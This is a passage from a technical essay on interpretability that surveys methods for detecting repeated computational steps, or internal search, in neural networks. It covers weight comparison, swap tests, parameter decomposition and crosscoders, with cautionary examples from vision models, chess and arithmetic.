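The repeated step in a search may then be the whole model, which runs once per token. This repetition is not evidence of search, because a language model also runs once per token when it copies out a recipe. Every pass uses the same weights and depends on the tokens that earlier passes produced, so the model shows the first two marks of search on any task. Evidence of search has to come from the other three marks.

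A smaller repeated step may still exist across tokens. In the toll-road example, the model adds two tolls when it writes "11" and again when it writes "6". If both passes use the same components for the addition, a researcher could find the step by comparing the two passes, but not by comparing successive layers within either one. Most of the other passes produce words like "costs" and "route", so the researcher would first have to work out which passes perform the search.

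The text helps with this, but it may not show how the model reaches its answer. A model could choose B in its first forward pass and then write a calculation to justify it. Nwadike and colleagues therefore want researchers to check both that each written step is valid and that the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process behind the answer. One test would be to change the written total for B from 6 to 16 and let the model continue. If it switches to A, the written total affects the choice. If it still picks B, it may have chosen B earlier, or it may have detected the error and added up the tolls again.

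An ordinary transformer can't easily keep a long search entirely out of the text it writes. At each layer, attention can use information from earlier tokens, but only from the layer directly below. In a model with 40 layers, a result that first appears at layer 30 can reach layer 31 at later tokens, but it can return to layer 1 only through the token that the model writes. So a chain of more than 40 dependent layer steps has to pass through written tokens, although the model might write them in a way that people can't interpret.

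Some newer designs remove this restriction. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) describes a training method called latent lookahead, in which the model looks several steps ahead by passing its internal state forward instead of committing to visible tokens. The method improved results on Sudoku and other planning tasks over ordinary next-token training. As with looped transformers, these steps would produce no text for researchers to read.

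## Finding a repeated step that nobody has described, and mistaking it for search

Most of the researchers who found a repeated step in a network already had a good idea of what it might be. Even Saparov and colleagues, who reconstructed each computation first, had to recognise path merging in the result. Researchers couldn't recognise an algorithm that no textbook describes, so to find one they would need a way to tell that two parts of a network do the same thing without knowing what that thing is.

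### Why comparing weights fails

The simplest method is to compare the weights of different layers. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) treats each layer's weights as one long vector and computes the cosine similarity between every pair of layers. The similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose each slot in the residual stream holds one feature. One layer copies feature 1 into slot 2, so its weight matrix has a 1 in row 2, column 1 and zeros everywhere else. Another layer copies feature 3 into slot 4, so its only non-zero entry is a 1 in row 4, column 3. Both layers perform the same operation, but their non-zero entries are in different positions, so the cosine similarity of the two matrices is 0.

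A matrix like this can be written as uvᵀ, where v is the direction it reads from and u is the direction it writes to. The cosine similarity of two such matrices is

cos(u, u′) × cos(v, v′),

which is high only if both layers read from nearly the same place and write to nearly the same place. That is a bad fit for a repeated step, because the second use has to read what the first one wrote.

| First layer | Second layer | Cosine similarity | Does the second layer use the first one's result? |
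|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 → slot 2 | Slot 3 → slot 4 | 0 | No |
| Slot 1 → slot 2 | Slot 2 → slot 3 | 0 | Yes |
| Slot 1 → slot 2 | Slot 1 → slot 2 | 1 | No |

Only the middle row shows a repeated step, and its similarity is 0. The layers with identical weights just add the same number to slot 2 twice. A network could clear its slots and reuse them, but an ordinary transformer doesn't have to. The weights can also differ because a perceptron's neurons are in a different order, which changes its weight matrices but not its function, or because two layers perform the same step in different units, as in the shortest-path network trained by Nerem and colleagues.

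A similar problem occurs in a real language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer with six attention heads, most of which attend at least weakly to the previous token. For all but one pair of the heads that share this behaviour, the matrices that determine what each head copies were about as similar as random matrices. Comparing these matrices would not have revealed what the heads have in common, although the heads work in parallel and so aren't a repeated step.

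Weights can also mislead in the other direction, since the looped block studied by Wu and colleagues did different things in different loops.

### Matching coordinates

A better test compares what two components do, after translating between the places and units they use. Call the components A and B. The researcher looks for a map P that puts B's inputs into the form A takes, and a map Q that puts A's outputs into the form B produces, so that

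B(x) ≈ Q(A(P(x))).

In the copying example, P moves slot 3 to slot 1, and Q moves slot 2 to slot 4. After this translation the two layers are identical.

Flexible enough translations will make almost anything match. If P and Q can be any linear maps, they can turn any matrix of the form uvᵀ into any other, so the test would count all simple copying operations as the same step. The test is more informative for operations that aren't linear, since no linear translation turns an addition into a minimum. But reversing the signs does turn a minimum into a maximum, because max(a, b) = −min(−a, −b). A researcher who allowed sign changes couldn't tell a network that keeps the shorter route from one that keeps the longer route without knowing what the numbers mean.

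Researchers can reduce this risk by fixing the translations before comparing the components. For example, if probes show that layer 3 stores the cost of a node in one direction and layer 6 stores it in another, researchers can translate between those directions without considering what the layers do with the cost. The match should then hold on new inputs, and one translation should work for several pairs of components. Researchers can also try equally flexible translations on components with different jobs. If those components match just as well, the original match is weak evidence that the components repeat the same step.

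### Swapping one component for another

Two components, A and B, may agree on recorded inputs and still differ in ways that affect the rest of the network. A swap test checks for this by replacing B with the translated version of A in the running network. If A and B perform the same step, the network's answers should stay the same.

This result should be compared with deleting B, because many networks tolerate the loss of a layer. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* includes both interventions on nine apparently redundant layers, either setting their weights to zero or replacing each layer's weights with those of its nearest non-redundant neighbour. If both do equally little damage, the copying experiment gives no evidence about whether the layers share a function. If copying does a lot of damage, the layers may still share a function, because copying weights doesn't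 account for differences between their coordinates.

Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, ran a swap test on a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and treats them as tokens. They first grouped consecutive layers with similar activations into a few phases. Swapping in a layer from the same phase preserved the network's accuracy, but swapping in one from a different phase made it collapse. So layers in the same phase are at least partly interchangeable, even though each has its own weights.

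A whole layer does many things at once, so finding a single step requires swapping something smaller. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) did this in a 12-layer language model that had memorised two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". The researchers found small pieces of the weights that each mattered for only one of these lines. They took two pairs of these pieces, both in the same layer, and exchanged the directions the pieces write to, without changing the directions they read from. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". Its predictions on most other text hardly changed.

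This is good evidence that the pieces do the jobs the researchers assigned to them, because the method that found them did not optimise for surviving an exchange. A suspected repeated step should give the opposite result. Exchanging the pieces at two layers, after translation, should leave the model's answers unchanged.

### Checking that one use feeds the next

Components that pass a swap test may still work independently, each making its own contribution to the answer. The second of the five marks of search requires each use to take in the results of earlier ones. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measure this for whole layers. Write g(h) for what a layer adds to the residual stream when the stream contains h. The effect of an earlier layer i on a later layer j is

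δ = gⱼ(h + gᵢ(h)) − gⱼ(h).

Suppose the stream holds the number 4 and the earlier layer adds 2. If the later layer adds half of what it receives, it adds 3 instead of the 2 it would add without the earlier layer, so δ is 1. If it always adds 3, δ is 0 and the layers are independent. Kim and Lim divide the size of δ by the size of the later layer's actual update, which gives ⅓ in the first case. For groups of three or more layers, they subtract the effects of smaller groups, leaving only the effect that needs the whole group.

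They applied this to neighbouring layers in seven language models at different stages of training. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the typical value rose during training from 0.35 to 0.62 for pairs of layers, and from 0.02 to 0.98 for groups of six. The values rose in every model and for every group size. Removing the joint effect from the stream also damaged the model's predictions more than removing a random change of the same size.

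So training makes layers depend on one another more. But random weights already produce a good deal of dependence (0.35 before training), so a detector would need a baseline like this one. Dependence also doesn't mean repetition. A layer that looks up a state's capital depends on an earlier layer that found the state, though the two may have nothing else in common.

### Parameter decomposition

Matching and swapping both require researchers to know which parts of the network to compare. An add-and-compare step might use a few neurons and a fraction of several attention heads, mixed in with unrelated computations. Parameter decomposition tries to separate the step from those computations by splitting the weights into parts, each of which the network needs on only a few inputs.

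Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of parts of the form uvᵀ. A second network learns to predict how necessary each part is for a given input, as a number g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the part by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 always stays fully on, while a part with g = 0 may end up anywhere between off and on. The method adjusts the parts and the predictions so that the network's output stays the same under these random changes, the parts add up to the original weights, and g is as low as possible. It doesn't need a description of the algorithm.

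One test network received 100 numbers, most of them zero, and had to turn each number x into x + ReLU(x). It had only 50 neurons, split equally between two layers, so it had to use several neurons for each number and each neuron for several numbers. The method split the weights into each layer's neurons into 100 components, one for each number. For every number, the matching components in the two layers used almost the same neurons as the original network. Every input needed the weights out of the neurons, so these formed a single component that spanned both layers. The method also worked with three layers, though the results depended on the random starting values.

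These results show that parameter decomposition can recover a mechanism spread over more than one layer. But the two layers split a single calculation between them, and the second doesn't apply the same step again to the first one's result. The network does apply one function, x + ReLU(x), to 100 different numbers, but the method returns 100 separate parts with no indication that they compute the same thing. A detector of repeated steps would still have to group those parts by the function they compute. The researchers also knew which parts of the two layers belonged together, because they had designed the task.

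Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Besides making random changes, they searched for the combinations of supposedly unnecessary parts whose removal did the most damage. They ended up with about 10,000 active parts, of which the model needs around 205 at any one token. They traced attention to previous tokens to one pair of parts spread over several heads. Removing one of these parts sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended strongly to them.

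To combine parts into larger components, they group those that the model tends to need at the same time. For two parts that it needs equally often, merging is worthwhile if

α < (c / (1 − c)) × (log₂ k) / 2,

where c is the chance that the model needs the second part when it needs the first, k is the number of components and α is a penalty on large components. With 10,000 components, the right-hand side is about 60 if c is 0.9 and 0.7 if c is 0.1. Nothing in the formula measures what the parts compute. In the transformer that climbs trees, the heads in early layers matter for almost every path, while those in later layers matter only for longer ones. Grouping by shared use could therefore keep apart the very parts that perform the same step. The method also ignores parts that work together at different tokens.

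The method would also struggle to separate steps that the network uses all the time, according to a comment on the LessWrong post *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which announced the study. The comment describes a case where several circuits in one layer are all active at every token of every text.

The parts are also not fully reproducible. When the researchers decomposed the same model again from different random starting values, the directions that parts read from had an average similarity of 0.52 to their closest match, and the directions they write to had 0.48, compared with 0.13 for untrained parts. A comparison between layers should therefore be repeated over several decompositions. The decomposition also misses some of the model's computation. With the unnecessary parts randomly weakened, the decomposed model predicted text only as well as the original had after 27% of its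 training compute.

Vigouroux and Sharkey's method uses less computation because it decomposes only what the model uses on chosen inputs. They used about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition to extract the parts that a four-layer model needs for CSS, the language that styles web pages. A researcher could choose route-finding problems instead, and would have to guess that the model searches on these problems, but not how it searches. However, Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that when a model has several mechanisms for one task, the decomposition may reproduce the model's output with only some of them. The method might therefore miss some copies of a step.

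Two other studies found chains of parts in which later parts use the results of earlier ones. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, trained a two-layer transformer on sequences in which a marker appears twice. The model had to predict the token that followed the first marker. In the first layer, this token attends to the marker before it and records that it follows the marker. In the second layer, the final marker attends to that token and copies it. The decomposition recovered both steps and needed only one part for each of the matrices that determine where the model attends. But the steps differ, because the first layer matches positions and the second matches what the first recorded.

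Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decomposed individual matrices into parts in models with up to 8 billion parameters. To judge whether one part feeds another, they computed a score by multiplying two numbers. One measures whether the parts are active on the same inputs, and the other is the inner product of the direction the earlier part writes to and the direction the later one reads from. In the copying table, this inner product is 1 for the middle row and 0 for the others, so it picks out the chain that cosine similarity misses. The researchers used the score to connect parts of a known circuit that completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Parts that detect the repeated name pass this information to a later part that helps the model avoid it, so the connected parts again have different jobs.

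Parameter decomposition has not yet produced a clear example of one function that a network applies at several layers, with each use feeding the next. It has revealed parts that do different jobs, and single jobs spread over several heads or layers. To find repetition, researchers would also need to compare what the parts compute and group those that match after translation.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder looks for what layers share in their activations instead of their weights. It extends the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites one layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from Anthropic, introduced a version that uses one dictionary for several layers. If xₗ stands for the activations at layer l, the crosscoder computes

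z = S(ReLU(Σₗ Eₗxₗ + b)).

Here z lists how active each feature is, Eₗ holds the weights that read the features from layer l, b is a list of constants, and S keeps only the most active features. Each layer has its own weights for reconstructing its activations from z, so a feature has one level of activity but can have a different direction at every layer. This could give a matching test the translation it needs, for example by linking the directions in which layers 3 and 6 store the cost of a node.

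A feature shared across layers doesn't show that the network repeats an operation. The residual stream carries information forward, so a feature that appears at ten layers may have been written only once. A repeated step also usually works on different contents each time. As the tree-climbing transformer moves from node 9 to node 2 and then to node 7, a crosscoder might find a feature for each node, but it has no feature for the repeated rule, which replaces a node with its parent. To find that rule, researchers would have to compare how features at one layer lead to features at the next.

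Crosscoders may not find features that depend on several layers. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight layers in each of four language models. They measured how much each feature's activity changed when they removed one layer's activations from the crosscoder's input, then divided the total change over all layers by the largest. For example, if removing each of three layers in turn changed a feature by 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and removing any other layer had no effect, the result would be 2. The average result was about 2, although the size of the crosscoder's weights suggested that each feature used more than seven of the eight layers.

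Demou and colleagues roughly doubled this average by making the features share patterns of weights across layers and hiding random layers during training. Their version also reconstructed the activations more accurately. But hiding layers penalises features that rely on only one layer, so the wider spread partly reflects the training method. Crosscoders haven't clearly identified a repeated function either. They couldn't do so alone, because they describe the contents of layers and not the operations that connect them.

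### Repetition without search

A detector could find a step that a network applies several times to its own results without having found anything resembling a search. Image recognition gives the clearest examples, because a network can work out what a picture shows by repeatedly improving a single estimate.

In a residual network, each layer adds its output to its input. *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) argues that many successive layers in these networks refine an estimate of the same features, rather than each building a new kind of representation. This would explain why deleting or reordering layers often does little harm.

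Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, expressed the idea mathematically. If a layer adds a small update F(h) to its input h, the network's error L changes according to

L(h + F(h)) ≈ L(h) + F(h) · ∇L(h),

where ∇L(h) is the direction in which the error grows fastest. An update that reduces the error must therefore point at least partly against that direction, as a step of gradient descent does. The formula holds for any small, helpful update, however the layer calculates it, so it doesn't identify a common operation. Their experiments suggested that the first few layers of a stage mostly build new features and the later ones mostly refine them. Simply making the layers share weights caused the activations to grow too large and the network to overfit, though known techniques reduced the problem.

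Jacobs and colleagues provide stronger evidence of repetition. They trained a replacement for DINOv2, a large vision transformer, to reproduce its activations at every layer as well as its output. The replacement has a few blocks and runs each one several times. With two blocks, it achieved 96% of the original's accuracy at classifying images, and with three it achieved 98%. In smaller models, randomly skipping layers during training made the layers more alike and the replacements more accurate. Along with the swap test, these results make substantial repetition likely, though they don't prove that the original layers in each phase compute one function, since a single block can do different things in different states.

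A detector would therefore wrongly report search in this image classifier. Researchers could test for such errors on networks like the one in *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026), which classifies images by running a single block repeatedly. Because the designers built in the repetition, researchers know in advance that a detector should find a repeated block, and they have no reason to assume the network is searching. The looped language models that settle into a cycle would also be a useful test.

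Some detectors would also check the wrong layers. Kim and Lim found that pairs of layers with more similar activations tend to depend on each other less. A stretch of layers with similar activations may therefore consist of small, nearly independent adjustments, while steps that build on one another may make the activations very different from layer to layer.

To separate refinement from search, researchers could check whether the network represents several possible answers, but an image classifier that only refines its answer may also raise the scores of both "dog" and "wolf" before settling on one. Changing the goal is a better test. A route-finder given a new destination should run the same step and choose a different route. The classifier has no goal to replace, because the picture alone determines the right label. Recovery from damage is a less useful test. Jacobs and colleagues found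 that their vision transformers tend to correct small disturbances to their activations, but a network that searches could do that too.

### Chess learned from a search engine's evaluations

The opposite mistake is to infer a search from behaviour that normally requires one. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss et al., 2024) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to imitate the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish evaluated the legal moves in positions from 10 million games, which gave about 15 billion training examples. It reaches its evaluations by searching through possible continuations, but the transformer had to predict them directly. To play, a short program uses the transformer to evaluate every legal move and picks the best. This system reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess.

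In the toll-road example, a traveller who has memorised that T costs 10 from A and 2 from B can compare 1 + 10 with 4 + 2 and leave S by the road to B. Someone had to search for those costs, but the traveller doesn't have to repeat that search. In a graph with thousands of nodes, the traveller would still need only one comparison at each junction.

A detector that relied on strong play would report a search inside the chess network, and one that found no repeated step would suggest that there was no search. Either might be wrong. "Without search" in the title means that no program explores future positions while the network plays, which leaves open what the network learned to do within a forward pass. Jenner and colleagues found that Leela's network, which also learned from the results of a search program, looks ahead. The paper's complete player does search in a shallow sense, because it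 compares all the legal moves by score, but people wrote the code for that comparison.

Researchers could repeat the Leela patching experiments on this network. They could also build series of positions in which the winning sequence gets one move longer each time while the rest of the board changes as little as possible. If the network traces the sequence step by step, its evaluations should become unreliable beyond a certain length. If it relies on familiar patterns, its mistakes should depend more on how unusual the positions are than on the sequence's length.

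Testing the network on a different goal would be harder to set up but more informative. In a variant of chess where players try to lose all their pieces, memorised evaluations would be of little use. A network that searched might play the variant reasonably well if researchers could find and replace the part that judges the resulting positions. Researchers would learn less from failure than from success, because the way the network chooses which moves to consider might also depend on the normal goal.

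### Arithmetic from many rules of thumb

A network can also reach correct answers by combining many simple rules. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how several language models, including Llama 3 8B, do short sums. They used interventions to identify the most important neurons, and found that many respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and raise the probability of answers that fit it.

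A few simple rules could be enough to solve 226 − 68. One neuron might support answers between 150 and 180, and another might support answers ending in 8. Both support 158, 168 and 178. A third neuron that supports numbers with a remainder of 2 after division by 3 would leave 158, the correct answer, without any neuron doing the subtraction. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that an unordered combination of such rules explains most of the models' accuracy.

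A detector could easily misclassify these neurons as search. Each does roughly the same thing, recognising a pattern and supporting certain answers, so a matching test with flexible translations might count them as one repeated step. Several answers also gain support before the strongest is chosen, which resembles scoring alternatives. But no use of the step depends on earlier ones, as it would in search. If the rules really are unordered, changing one neuron's output should change the support for an answer without changing what the other neurons do.

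Children learn a different way to add on paper. To add 58 and 67, they add 8 and 7, write 5 and carry 1, then add 5, 6 and the carried 1 to get 12. The answer is 125. They repeat one step from right to left, and each repetition depends on the previous carry. If a network worked this way, changing the carry inside it should change the next digit. The network should also add longer numbers by repeating the step, as long as it had enough layers or could write out its work. But repeating this step wouldn't be a search, just as climbing a tree towards its root isn't.

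Collections of rules are harder to exclude in tasks that do involve a choice. On the toll-road graph, a network might have learned to avoid B whenever the road from B to T costs more than 7. It would correctly switch from B to A if that toll rose from 2 to 9, just as Bellman-Ford does. But if the toll from A to T also rose from 10 to 20, B would be the better choice again, at 13 against 21, and a network following the rule would still choose A. To detect such rules, researchers would have to change several tolls at once, in combinations that weren't in the network's training data. They would also have to check that changing a stored cost inside the network changes every choice that depends on it.
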